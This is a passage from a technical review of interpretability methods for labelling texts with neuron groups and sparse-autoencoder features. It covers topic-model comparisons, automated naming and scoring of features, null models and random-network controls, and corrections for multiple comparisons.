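A mechanistic model might find the same groups of documents as a word-based one and merely describe them better. To check, Zheng and colleagues correlated topics between the two versions of latent Dirichlet allocation, using each topic's share in every document, and paired the topics with the strongest correlations.

On congressional bills and Wikipedia, over 70 per cent of the mechanistic topics had a correlation of at least 0.5 with a word-based topic, and they differed from the word-based topics mainly in how they were described. On Reddit comments and poems, nearly all the correlations were below 0.5 and many were below 0.2, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as evidence of new topics. One Reddit topic gathers expressions of surprise and disbelief. The correlations on 20 Newsgroups fell in between, and one topic there combines political subjects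 with a critical tone.

These examples are believable, but low correlation alone is weak evidence that a topic is new. Two runs of the word-based model also disagree, with an average distance of 0.77 on the three hard collections, so many of its topics would probably fail to match a different model's. Correlating two runs of the same model would show how much disagreement to expect without any new topics.

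Both examples also mix subject matter with tone or replace it with tone. A literary scholar may want this, but it will lower agreement with labels that record only the subject.

### Is the autoencoder already a topic model?

Zheng and colleagues use an autoencoder to prepare data for a topic model. Girrbach and Akata argue that the separate topic model is unnecessary in principle, because minimizing a sparse autoencoder's loss already fits a topic model.

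Their argument starts from a document embedding, a single list of numbers that represents a whole text. They imagine that a process like the one in latent Dirichlet allocation generates this embedding, but with directions instead of words. The process first draws the document's topic shares θ. It then repeatedly draws a topic according to those shares and adds a direction typical of that topic, multiplied by a random strength. The embedding D is the sum of these many contributions plus a little random noise.

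The derivation needs three assumptions:

- There are very many contributions, each very small, and their total strength stays finite.
- All contributions from one topic point in the same direction.
- The total strengths of different topics are independent of one another, given the topic shares.

The embedding then simplifies to D = sWθ + noise, where s is the total strength, the columns of W are the topic directions, and θ holds the topic shares. The topic activations are a = sθ, which add up to s because the shares add up to one.

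The most probable activations for an embedding are those that minimise the negative logarithm of their probability. Noise with a normal distribution and variance σ² contributes the squared error divided by 2σ². If s has an exponential distribution with rate β, it contributes βs, and if all topic shares are equally likely beforehand, they contribute only a constant. The quantity to minimise is therefore

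‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + β(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K)

This is the autoencoder's loss, apart from a constant factor. W is the decoder, and the encoder learns to quickly estimate a. Dividing the activations by their sum gives the topic shares, so if the only two active features have values of 3 and 1, the mixture is 75 per cent the first topic and 25 per cent the second. Girrbach and Akata give a similar argument for autoencoders that fix the number of active features.

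The derivation's weakest step treats the topic shares that a document ends up with as equal to the θ first drawn. The contributions are random, so the two can differ, and the approximation is accurate only when a parameter κ is large. But the derivation then sets κ to 1 to obtain the exponential distribution. At that value, a topic with an intended share of 50 per cent would have an actual share that typically varies by about 35 percentage points. The final formula still holds for the simplified model, D = sWθ + noise, which is a reasonable topic model in its own right, but the formula follows from the original process less closely than the argument suggests.

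The derivation also doesn't prove that the "topics" are subjects. W may contain a direction for any property that varies between documents, and Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that embeddings also encode sentiment, length and style. If a collection mixes long reports with short posts, one of the autoencoder's features could represent length, and the derivation would apply equally well.

### Merging features into topics

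An autoencoder has thousands of features and no word lists, so Girrbach and Akata add two steps before they compare it with other topic models. They first learn a list of word probabilities for each feature from the documents in which it is active. A separate background list accounts for words that are common across all documents. They then represent each feature by the weighted average of its words' embeddings and use k-means to merge similar features into the desired number of topics. Changing that number doesn't require retraining the autoencoder.

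They tested the method on newsgroup posts, film reviews, restaurant reviews, *Daily Mail* articles and tweets. For each collection they trained an autoencoder with 3,072 features on embeddings from Granite-R2, a model that specialises in representing documents. A language model, Microsoft's Phi-4, then rated the topics' word lists from 0 to 100 and took an intrusion test in which guessing would succeed 17 per cent of the time. The table compares the averages with the best of eight neural topic models on each measure:

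| Number of topics | Intruders found: merged features | Intruders found: best other model | Rating: merged features | Rating: best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54% | 45% | 77 | 70 |
| 200 | 47% | 38% | 76 | 68 |
| 500 | 40% | 32% | 71 | 60 |

The lead is consistent, and the topics overlapped less than those of most competitors. However, the comparison does not include latent Dirichlet allocation, which outperformed both newer models when Hoyle and colleagues (2025) tested topics with people. Girrbach and Akata left out BERTopic because it gives each document at most one topic.

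A test in the appendix comes closer to text labelling. For each document, Phi-4 classified two topics as relevant or irrelevant, one that the model being tested had marked as active and one that it had not. With the merged features, Phi-4 classified the active topic as relevant in only 38 per cent of cases on average, compared with 29 per cent for the best competitor.

Girrbach and Akata explain that active topics are often broad, so they are hard to recognise in a document. The figure did rise from 34 per cent with 50 topics to 44 per cent with 500. They also say that a feature's activation doesn't always reflect how important the topic is. A labeller that used only the strongest topics might do better, but they don't report results for one. Nor do they compare the topics with human categories, even though the newsgroup posts are already sorted into 20.

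### Themes or controls?

Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are themes that combine to explain an embedding, and that single features may be poorly suited to controlling a model. They cite other researchers' failures at steering, which means changing a model's activations to influence what it writes, but they ran no steering tests themselves. Their derivation doesn't rule out steering, since adding more of a theme's direction to a sum of themes would seem a natural way to strengthen that theme.

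Zheng and colleagues successfully steered Gemma using whole topics instead of single features. They averaged the directions of a topic's features, weighting each by its feature's probability in the topic, and scaled the result to length 1. While Gemma generated text, they set the component of its activations along this direction to a chosen value.

With a sports topic and the opening "A text about", the weakest steering produced a text about local history, while medium steering produced one about the NBA draft. For each topic, a language model compared texts steered at several strengths with an equal number of unsteered texts and picked the one that best matched the topic's summary. When the topics came from latent Dirichlet allocation, it picked a steered text in 84 to 99 per cent of trials, depending on the collection. If steering had no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

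The texts became less natural as the steering grew stronger. Zheng and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when the original model assigns lower probability to the words in a text. Perplexity was about 6.2 for ordinary texts, 7.5 to 8.9 at the medium setting and 11 to 20 at the strongest. They describe these values as close to the baseline, which is reasonable for the weaker settings but not for the strongest. Some increase is unavoidable, because the model assigns lower probability even to fluent text when its subject is unusual.

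A further test supports both groups of researchers. Zheng and colleagues measured how much steering towards a topic raised the probability of existing documents on that topic relative to other documents. Directions built from all of a topic's features had a larger effect than those built from the top one, five or ten, as one would expect if each feature held only a fragment of a theme. A similar argument is made for using groups of neurons instead of single ones.

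Successful steering is evidence that a topic's direction affects what the model writes about. Removing the direction also made documents on the topic less probable, much as silencing a group of neurons can harm performance on its subject. Neither result shows that a given document has the right label.

### The missing comparison with neurons

Zheng and colleagues compare sparse autoencoder features with words, and Girrbach and Akata compare them with words and document embeddings. Neither study includes a model built from groups of raw neurons. Lim and Lauw use neurons and hidden-state positions but no autoencoder. All three studies include newsgroup posts, but their scores aren't directly comparable because they used different language models, numbers of topics and measures of coherence.

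Preprocessing could account for part of any difference. Zheng and colleagues count only strong activations, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are most specific at their very highest activations. Counting only strong neuron activations would therefore remove much of the ambiguity that comes from moderate ones. Removing neurons that respond to grammar or formatting would help further. Yu and colleagues did neither when they averaged the absolute activations of every neuron over whole texts, so directly comparing the two published methods would exaggerate the benefit of the autoencoder.

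A fair test would train the autoencoder on the same feed-forward activations used for the neurons, then count, filter and model features and neurons in the same way. It would keep the number of topics fixed and score the resulting labels against human categories on new texts. It should also include word counts, since they already match those categories about as well as features do.

Autoencoders also have practical drawbacks that neuron groups avoid. Ready-made ones exist for only a handful of models, and Zheng and colleagues warn that topic quality depends on the layer, the autoencoder's training data and the accuracy of the feature descriptions. They chose layer 10 because its features worked best for topics. Both approaches require running the language model. On one high-end graphics processor, Zheng and colleagues processed about eight Wikipedia articles a second, or roughly half an hour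 for all 14,290.

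## How does a group get its name, and does the name fit?

Researchers usually name a neuron group, expert or feature by showing a person or a language model the texts that activate it most strongly. They may use only a few texts for this. Herbst and colleagues, for example, used 20 passages for each expert. A labeller may then apply the name to thousands of other texts that were not used to choose it.

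### Naming and scoring with a language model

The standard automated method for naming neurons comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to name all 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. Given only this description and some passages, it then predicted the neuron's activation on every token, a step called simulation. The name's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

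Suppose a neuron responds to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and GPT-4 names it "days of the week". On the six words "We meet on Wednesday and Thursday", the actual activations might be 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 and those predicted from the name 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 10. The correlation is 0.63. If the test passage is only "We meet on Wednesday", the correlation is 1, because predicting 10 instead of 8 doesn't lower it. The correlation therefore depends on whether the test includes a word for which the name leads to a wrong prediction.

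According to OpenAI's summary, over 1,000 neurons had names that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and people wrote better names than GPT-4 did. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports an average score of 0.16 for a sample of 400 neurons. A good name may score low because the simulation is poor, or a neuron may respond to so many things that no short name would fit.

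Simulation is also expensive, so researchers often use two cheaper tests. In detection, a judge reads the name and a passage and decides whether the passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, the judge sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the name. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes software for these tests, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with a Llama 3.1 judge, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Detection is closer to topic labelling because the judge matches the name to the whole passage.

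### What the top examples leave out

Suppose a group is active on 1,000 texts in a collection of 100,000. Nineteen of the 20 texts with the highest scores are about cooking, so a language model names the group "cooking". But only 300 of the 1,000 active texts are about cooking, and the whole collection contains 2,000 cooking texts. Labelling every active text "cooking" would therefore give a precision of 30 per cent (300/1,000) and a recall of 15 per cent (300/2,000). We would have estimated precision at 95 per cent from the top 20 texts alone, and we could not have estimated recall from them.

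A detection test can repeat this mistake. Suppose the judge recognises cooking texts perfectly and says "yes" to each one. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on active and inactive texts:

| Source of the active texts | Judge says "yes" to active texts | Judge says "yes" to inactive texts | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 20 | 95% | 1.7% | 0.97 |
| All 1,000 at random | 30% | 1.7% | 0.64 |

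Even the second version overstates the group's recall. A test with 100 active and 100 inactive texts would contain about 30 active cooking texts and fewer than two inactive ones, so about 95 per cent of the cooking texts in the test would activate the group. In the collection, only 15 per cent do, because inactive texts outnumber active ones by 99 to 1. To estimate recall, a researcher has to weight the results by these proportions or start from a sample of cooking texts and count how many activate the group.

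### The same neuron in different collections

Top examples can also share a clear theme that disappears when the collection of texts changes. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took sentences from four sources and looked at the ten that most activated each neuron. (Their "neurons" are positions in BERT's final hidden state, not feed-forward units.) Among Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, its top examples were historical events that began with a date. In novels, they included characters pulling out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie.

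The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources. They attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each source occupies its own region of the activation space, and nearby sentences tend to be similar. The most extreme sentences in any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, but they come from a different region for each source. This also explains why random directions did as well as neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 82 per cent of the top-ten lists for random directions and 80 per cent of those for neurons.

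The annotators were another source of error. Both saw a pattern in 14 per cent of randomly drawn sets of ten sentences, and one of them did in a further 38 per cent. Unusual sentences also distorted the results, since the 1 per cent of Quora questions furthest from the others supplied 48 per cent of the top examples from Quora. The illusion remained, however, when the researchers removed these questions.

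Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. For text labels, the most important dataset is the one being labelled. A group name based on chat prompts, as Yu and colleagues' names were, needs to be checked again before anyone uses it to label news articles.

### Testing the name in both directions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the GPT-4 names that had scored at least 0.8. For each name, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the name covered them. Any activation above zero counted, however weak.

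The neurons responded to 64 per cent of the phrases that fitted their names, and the names covered 50 per cent of the phrases that activated the neurons. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall. This is the reverse of the cooking example, because they use the name to predict the activation, while a text labeller uses the activation to predict the topic. Even the best-scoring names were wrong in a large share of cases. The neuron that GPT-4 named "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentioned no day.

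These names could still score above 0.8 because the original test used only ten passages per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. If one passage in 200 mentions Thursday, the five random passages have about a 2.5 per cent chance of including one that does. However, counting every activation above zero is a strict test. If only strong activations were included, the name would probably cover a larger share of them, but the neuron would count as responding to fewer of the phrases that fit the name.

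The study also tested groups of neurons. For each name, the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise the concept from the activations of the 16 neurons with the most similar names. These classifiers reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for classifiers that used 16 random neurons from one layer. With single neurons, the gap was much larger (0.60 compared with 0.29). Similar names are therefore a poor reason to group neurons, and a trained classifier can score well even when the names contribute little.

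In a second test, Huang and colleagues used activation patching. If some neurons represent places, for example, copying their activations from "The capital of Canada is" into the same sentence about France should make the model answer "Ottawa". On most tasks, neurons chosen by the names GPT-4 gave them changed the answer about as often as random ones. Neurons whose measured activations tracked the concept did far better. A label can be good even if its neurons don't affect the answer, but the result shows that searching by name would miss the neurons most closely tied to the concept.

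*SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a simpler test based on the same study. A language model reads a feature's name and writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. Researchers run all ten through the original model, take the highest activation in each text, and compare the averages of the two groups. The test can show that a feature named "cooking" doesn't respond to cooking, but it can't reveal the other 700 texts in the example above. The invented texts may also be more typical of the topic than real ones.

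### Detection with near misses

A detection test for a group label should use texts that were not used to name the group, taken from the full range of activations. It should also include texts that almost fit the name. For "cooking", these might be restaurant reviews, articles about nutrition, and instructions for mixing paint. Random texts are usually so far from cooking that a group that responds to food in general would pass the test just as easily. OpenAI's researchers found that names for single neurons scored better after GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples and revised the names based on the neuron's activations on them.

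Random texts are especially poor for checking a group's name when the group is rarely active. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only about 0.01 per cent of tokens. A random sample would probably contain neither, so it wouldn't show that the name "Socrates" covers only half of what the feature responds to.

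The way researchers build a test can also reveal the answers. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, the stored fuzzing tests for a set of GPT-2 features mostly used 17-token passages centred on the highest activation. Chen compared the language-model judges with a rule that doesn't use the name and answers "yes" if the middle token is marked. The rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the judges. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks on inactive passages were placed at random instead, the rule would still score 0.880.

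There is no good evidence that the judges used this shortcut. In the few cases where the middle token pointed to the wrong answer, they rarely followed it. But because the shortcut was available, a score of 0.84 on this test can't by itself show that a name is good. Chen recommends reporting the best score available without the name, and uses shuffled names as a control. In another test, with 400 of GPT-4's original names, a different judge scored 0.197 with the right names and 0.017 with shuffled ones, so those names carried some information, but not very much.

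Scores also vary a lot when researchers repeat a test. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means each feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 means the differences between features do not last. Each cell gives figures for two open models, Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

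| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the name | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Model that wrote the name | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Collection of texts | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of activating texts | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |

Wording has little effect on detection scores, but neither test gives a feature a stable score when the texts change. Scores may reasonably differ between collections, because a feature can have a clear meaning in web pages and none in program code, but they should stay about the same across random draws from one collection. For detection, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores over hundreds of features were much steadier. Someone with 20 neuron groups can't rely on such an average and should test each name on several draws before deciding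 which to trust.

### Tests that need no name

A low detection score doesn't show whether the problem is the name or the group. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test the group without using its name by adapting the intrusion test from topic models. A judge sees five short passages, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and picks out the odd one. The four activating passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test can cover weak activations as well as strong ones.

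The researchers acted as the human judges themselves, on 56 features from a small model. They found the intruder 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and 78 per cent of the time when the passages came from the highest tenth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features in much the same order as the researchers did (a correlation of 0.85), although its scores were usually lower. When a name fails a detection test, the group probably needs a better name if people can still find the intruder, but a new name is unlikely to help if they can't.

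This test may be too easy because the passages have marks on the tokens that activate the feature, while the intruder has marks on random tokens. If a feature always responds to nouns, a judge could spot the intruder because it has a marked "of". A version for topic labels could avoid this by showing whole texts without marks.

Paulo and Belrose also showed Llama 3.1 70B sets of five passages that all activated the same feature, four from the highest tenth of its range and one from the lowest. The model picked out the weakly activating passage in 51 per cent of cases. If features meant the same thing at every strength, it would have had to guess and would have been right close to 20 per cent of the time. A name based on the strongest examples may therefore describe the weaker ones badly, even for features that researchers trained to be specific.

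### Several names for one neuron

If a group responds to both cooking and chemistry, two names may be better than one that covers both. NeuronScope, by Liu and colleagues, takes this approach with single neurons, giving a neuron several descriptions if it needs them. GPT-4o first writes broad draft descriptions of the strongest examples and splits them into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #". The system then clusters these conditions, rather than the activating texts, by meaning and keeps one from each cluster. GPT-4o rewrites each remaining condition up to five times, with eight candidates per round, and keeps the version that best predicts the neuron's activations.

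The researchers applied the method to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers in three models. They found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting raised the average correlation between predicted and actual activations by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of Llama. The versions with and without rewriting had the same number of meanings, so this gain measures the benefit of rewriting, not of splitting. The researchers compared the method with another naming method only through examples.

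Some of those examples suggest that NeuronScope overcounts meanings. The other method described one Llama neuron as responding to certain American cities, often those with a university. NeuronScope gave it three meanings: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns linked to notable institutions or events, and populated places anywhere in the world. Rolla and the towns in the second group are all populated places, so these look more like one subject at three levels of detail than three separate ones.

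### "Science", "biology" or "bees"?

How specific a name is can affect its measured fit more than the choice between two similar phrases. Suppose a group is active on 1,000 texts. Of these, 950 are about science, including 800 about biology, and 180 of the biology texts are about bees. The whole collection has 10,000 science texts, 3,000 biology texts and 200 bee texts.

| Name | Precision | Recall | F1 |
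|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 95% | 9.5% | 0.17 |
| Biology | 80% | 27% | 0.40 |
| Bees | 18% | 90% | 0.30 |

The label "science" will rarely be wrong for texts that activate the group, but the group misses over nine-tenths of science texts. It catches nearly every text about bees, so a beekeeper could use it as a first filter, but would have to discard four-fifths of the results. "Biology" has the highest F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, and a different use may call for a different balance.

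Vague wording makes it harder to tell which level a name refers to. Huang and colleagues report that more than 30 per cent of the names GPT-4 wrote contain the phrase "related to". They cite a neuron named for geographical locations, "particularly related to Shanghai". If the neuron does not activate on Paris, one judge could count this as an error and another could say that it fits the name. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao, one of the researchers, with first noticing that the names were too broad.

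There may be no single correct level of detail for a name. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, researchers can judge whether a feature represents one concept only after that level is fixed. A feature for bees is one concept in a scheme that lists insects separately, but only part of one in a scheme whose most specific topic is biology. Researchers who compare groups with human topics should therefore take the level from the human scheme before they score any names. If they have to choose a level from the data, they need separate texts to measure how well the chosen name fits.

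## When does a convincing cluster mean nothing?

Suppose every text in a collection has one score, such as the average activation of a single neuron, and the scores follow a normal distribution. The distribution has one peak and no gaps, so the texts don't form separate groups. K-means with K = 2 will still divide them at the mean. The centre of each half lies √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from the mean. The two clusters explain about 64 per cent of the variance, which is the square of this distance. Three clusters explain 81 per cent and four explain 88 per cent.

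These clusters would be easy to name. Among 10,000 texts, the 20 with the most extreme scores at each end lie about three standard deviations or more from the mean. If the score reflects formality, they might be chat messages at one end and contracts at the other, and a language model would name the two clusters accordingly. But 38 per cent of the texts lie within half a standard deviation of the boundary, where texts on opposite sides hardly differ.

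With thousands of neurons, k-means can split the texts in two along the direction in which they vary most. If that direction accounts for 30 per cent of the variance, the split explains about 19 per cent of the total. The direction might reflect only the length of the texts.

A good fit can mislead even when the data do have hidden structure. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions present in each example. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder to recover the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, all four autoencoders explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the fourth found 43 per cent. They mainly found the most common directions, which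 suggests that a method could describe a collection well on average and still miss its rarer subjects.

### Data with no clusters

A null model is artificial data that shares some simple statistics with the real data but lacks the structure a researcher is looking for. The researcher clusters both the same way and checks whether the real data give a clearly better result.

The easiest null model to build shuffles each neuron's values among the texts. This keeps every neuron's average and spread but removes any connection between neurons. Real data can easily score better than the shuffled data, because neurons may vary together for many reasons, including text length. IterD's groups were far better than those expected from independent random numbers, but that comparison has the same weakness.

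A stricter null model also keeps the correlations between neurons. It builds each artificial text from the M real ones:

artificial text = mean + (g₁d₁ + … + g_M d_M) / √(M − 1)

Here d₁ to d_M are the real texts' differences from the mean text, and g₁ to g_M are random draws from a standard normal distribution. The resulting points form one continuous cloud. If k-means explains as much variance in this cloud as in the real data, the clusters found in the real data may just be parts of a continuum.

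K-means can explain more variance than it would for a bell curve even when the data have no clusters. For example, with K = 2 it explains 75 per cent of the variance in scores spread evenly between two limits. Activations rarely follow a bell curve, so the researcher should also check whether few texts lie between neighbouring centres.

### Other starts, other texts, other values of K

A cluster that depends on an accident of the procedure should change or disappear when the procedure is repeated. A researcher can run the clustering from several random starts and use the adjusted Rand index (ARI) to measure how closely the results agree. She can also group the neurons twice, using a separate half of the texts each time, and compare the two groupings.

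A low ARI is a good reason to reject the clusters. In a perfectly round two-dimensional cloud, for example, no cut through the centre is better than another, and two cuts at right angles have an ARI of about 0. A high ARI is weaker evidence for accepting the clusters, because k-means will split a large sample from a bell curve near its mean every time, producing clusters that are stable but meaningless.

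The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is a poor way to check the choice of K, the number of groups. If 10 equal groups each split into two equal halves, the ARI between the old and new groupings is only about 0.64, although no text has moved from one original group to another. A more useful check is whether each of the 20 smaller groups lies mostly inside one of the 10 larger ones. If the texts in a "law" group scatter over many groups when K changes, the group is probably a result of the original choice of K.

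### Networks that have learned nothing

Another kind of null model keeps the real texts but replaces the language model with one that has random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights:

- the ordinary trained model
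- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer
- the model as it was before training
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random numbers for every token, so that no word has a consistent representation

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features, and the researchers tested the descriptions by fuzzing and detection. On both tests, the random models scored much closer to the trained model than to the control, which was near chance. The autoencoders' explained variance was also broadly similar for random and trained models. None of these measures could therefore reliably show whether a model had learned anything.

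Heap and colleagues also calculated the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens, which is 0 if the feature activates on only one token and higher if it activates on many. This measure did differ between the models, rising from layer to layer in the trained ones but staying low in the random ones. The features below are all individual examples from layer 16 of the largest model, not averages.

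| Version of the model | What the feature responds to | Entropy | Fuzzing score (chance = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Numbers in addresses and documents | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| Trained | Words to do with death and funerals | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Random, trained embeddings | "Record" | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Random, trained embeddings | "Blind" | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Control | No clear pattern | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The feature for death and funerals is the only one that resembles a topic, but it has a lower fuzzing score than the feature for "record". A researcher who relied only on fuzzing scores would therefore prefer a word detector to a topic detector.

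A random network can detect words because it receives the same numbers for a word each time and turns them into similar activations. The untrained model had a feature for "trainers" that responded to tennis coaches, medical training equipment and Asics shoes. Another, for "papers", responded to sandpaper, essays and vehicle documents. Labelling texts with these features would group texts on unrelated subjects because they share a word.

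Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may do more than preserve the structure of their input. When they passed word vectors through a small random network, the vectors became easier to rebuild from a few features. They leave open how much this effect contributes to the main result.

### What the critics said

The paper's first title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and it caused some alarm among researchers who use the method. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one commenter accepted the results but attributed them to the scoring. A feature that responds to a single token is the easiest kind for a language model to describe, so randomly initialized models can score well without complex features.

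The same commenter pointed out that Anthropic had tested random weights on a one-layer model in 2023. The researchers found many single-token features but could not make much sense of the others. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

This reply is convincing, and the entropy results support it. Only the trained models had features that both responded to many tokens and had accurate descriptions. The current version of the paper says that the findings don't imply that autoencoders fail to learn meaningful features, so the two sides hold similar views. The criticism of the scores still stands. A researcher who wants topic labels should report how many features both score well and respond to a range of words, and compare that number with a random model's.

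### Random features in a trained network

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. Some of their autoencoders had a fixed random encoder, so chance determined which inputs tended to activate each feature. Others had a fixed random decoder, which made each feature's direction random. In a third version, which they call "soft-frozen", the decoder could change but had to stay close to its random starting point.

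The table gives results for one type of autoencoder with 73,728 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The concept columns show how accurately a classifier could recognise concepts such as news topics, languages and professions from the one or five features that tracked them best. Random guessing would score 0.50. The editing column measures whether changing the features alters one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

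| Autoencoder | Concepts, one feature | Concepts, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The features' descriptions also scored almost as well with a soft-frozen decoder as with a fully trained one (0.88 and 0.90).

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the random versions match fully trained autoencoders. Their summary compares the trained autoencoder with the random decoder on concepts and with the soft-frozen decoder on editing, but neither decoder comes close to the trained autoencoder on both. In their significance tests across several layers and models, the trained autoencoders did better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concepts and 20 of 30 on editing.

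The soft-frozen decoder's good scores may also come partly from learning, because its directions were not completely random. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction it might learn, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

The results for single features are still a useful warning. A trained model's activations carry information about topics, so among 73,728 random features some will track a given topic fairly well. Testing on new texts won't expose these chance matches, because a random direction that lines up with a topic will still do so there. A fairer test compares the best feature with the best of an equal number of random directions.

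*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false positives in this field, lists further null models, such as partly trained networks and randomly rotated activations. A rotation replaces each neuron with a mixture of many neurons but leaves the distances between texts unchanged. K-means started from the same texts will therefore form the same clusters, so these clusters aren't evidence that individual neurons are the right units for finding topics.

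### Words, length, language and format

A simpler test for the effect of vocabulary leaves out the language model. The researcher clusters the same texts by word counts, with the same K, and calculates the ARI with the human topics for both these clusters and the neuron clusters. She can do the same with document embeddings from a separate model. Han and colleagues similarly checked whether prompts with similar meanings explained the overlap between different tasks' neurons.

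If word counts match human topics as well as the neuron clusters do, the clusters may still be good topic labels, but there is no evidence that activations were needed to find them. To measure what the neurons add, the researcher can train one classifier on word counts and another on word counts plus neuron-group scores, then compare them on new texts.

Length, language and format need a different test, because they often vary with topic. Suppose a collection has 100 court rulings, 80 of them long, and 100 match reports, 20 of them long. A neuron group that responds only to length separates the two topics with 80 per cent accuracy and an ARI of about 0.36. If the researcher instead picks 20 long and 20 short texts on each topic, the group's accuracy falls to 50 per cent and its ARI to about 0.

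A researcher can test whether clusters follow topic or format by using four kinds of text: football contracts, football news reports, music contracts and music news reports. Clusters that follow topic will group the football contracts with the football reports, while clusters that follow format will group all the contracts together. The same design works for language, with texts on each subject in French and English. Matching texts this way removes only the differences the researcher has thought of, and it may leave her with few texts.

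### Choosing and testing on the same texts

Suppose a researcher has 100 texts, half of them about law, and 10,000 neurons that have nothing to do with law. A typical neuron's correlation with the topic will be about 0.1 in either direction by chance, and the highest of the 10,000 will be about 0.37. If she picks that neuron and reports its correlation on the same texts, she will seem to have found a law neuron, but its expected correlation on new texts is zero.

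The same problem arises with less obvious choices. With 30 layers, four values of K and five random starts, a researcher can produce 600 clusterings from one model, and the one that best matches the human topics will look better than it should. The researcher should make all such choices on one set of texts and measure the match on another.

A random split may not keep the two sets independent. If all the law texts come from one court's website, both sets will share the same headings and standard phrases, and a neuron group that responds to those will pass the test. Holding out whole sources, such as all the texts from a second court, is safer.

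### Three hundred comparisons

A researcher who tests many possible matches can find false ones even on held-out texts. If she compares 10 clusters with 30 topics, she makes 300 comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent level, an average of 15 will appear significant even if no cluster matches any topic. She could then have a significant result to support a name for every cluster.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so with 300 comparisons a match needs a p-value below 0.05/300, or about 0.00017. This keeps the chance of any false match at or below 5 per cent, but it may miss real matches. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and is meant to limit the expected share of false matches among those accepted. It ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and accepts every match up to the last one whose p-value is no greater than 0.05 × its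 rank / 300. For 20 matches to be accepted, for example, the twentieth-lowest p-value must be at most 0.0033.

A third option is to shuffle the topic labels among the texts, recalculate all 300 matches and record the strongest, then repeat this a thousand times. A real match should be stronger than the strongest match in 95 per cent of the shuffles. This method also accounts for the comparisons not being independent, since a text in one cluster can't be in another.

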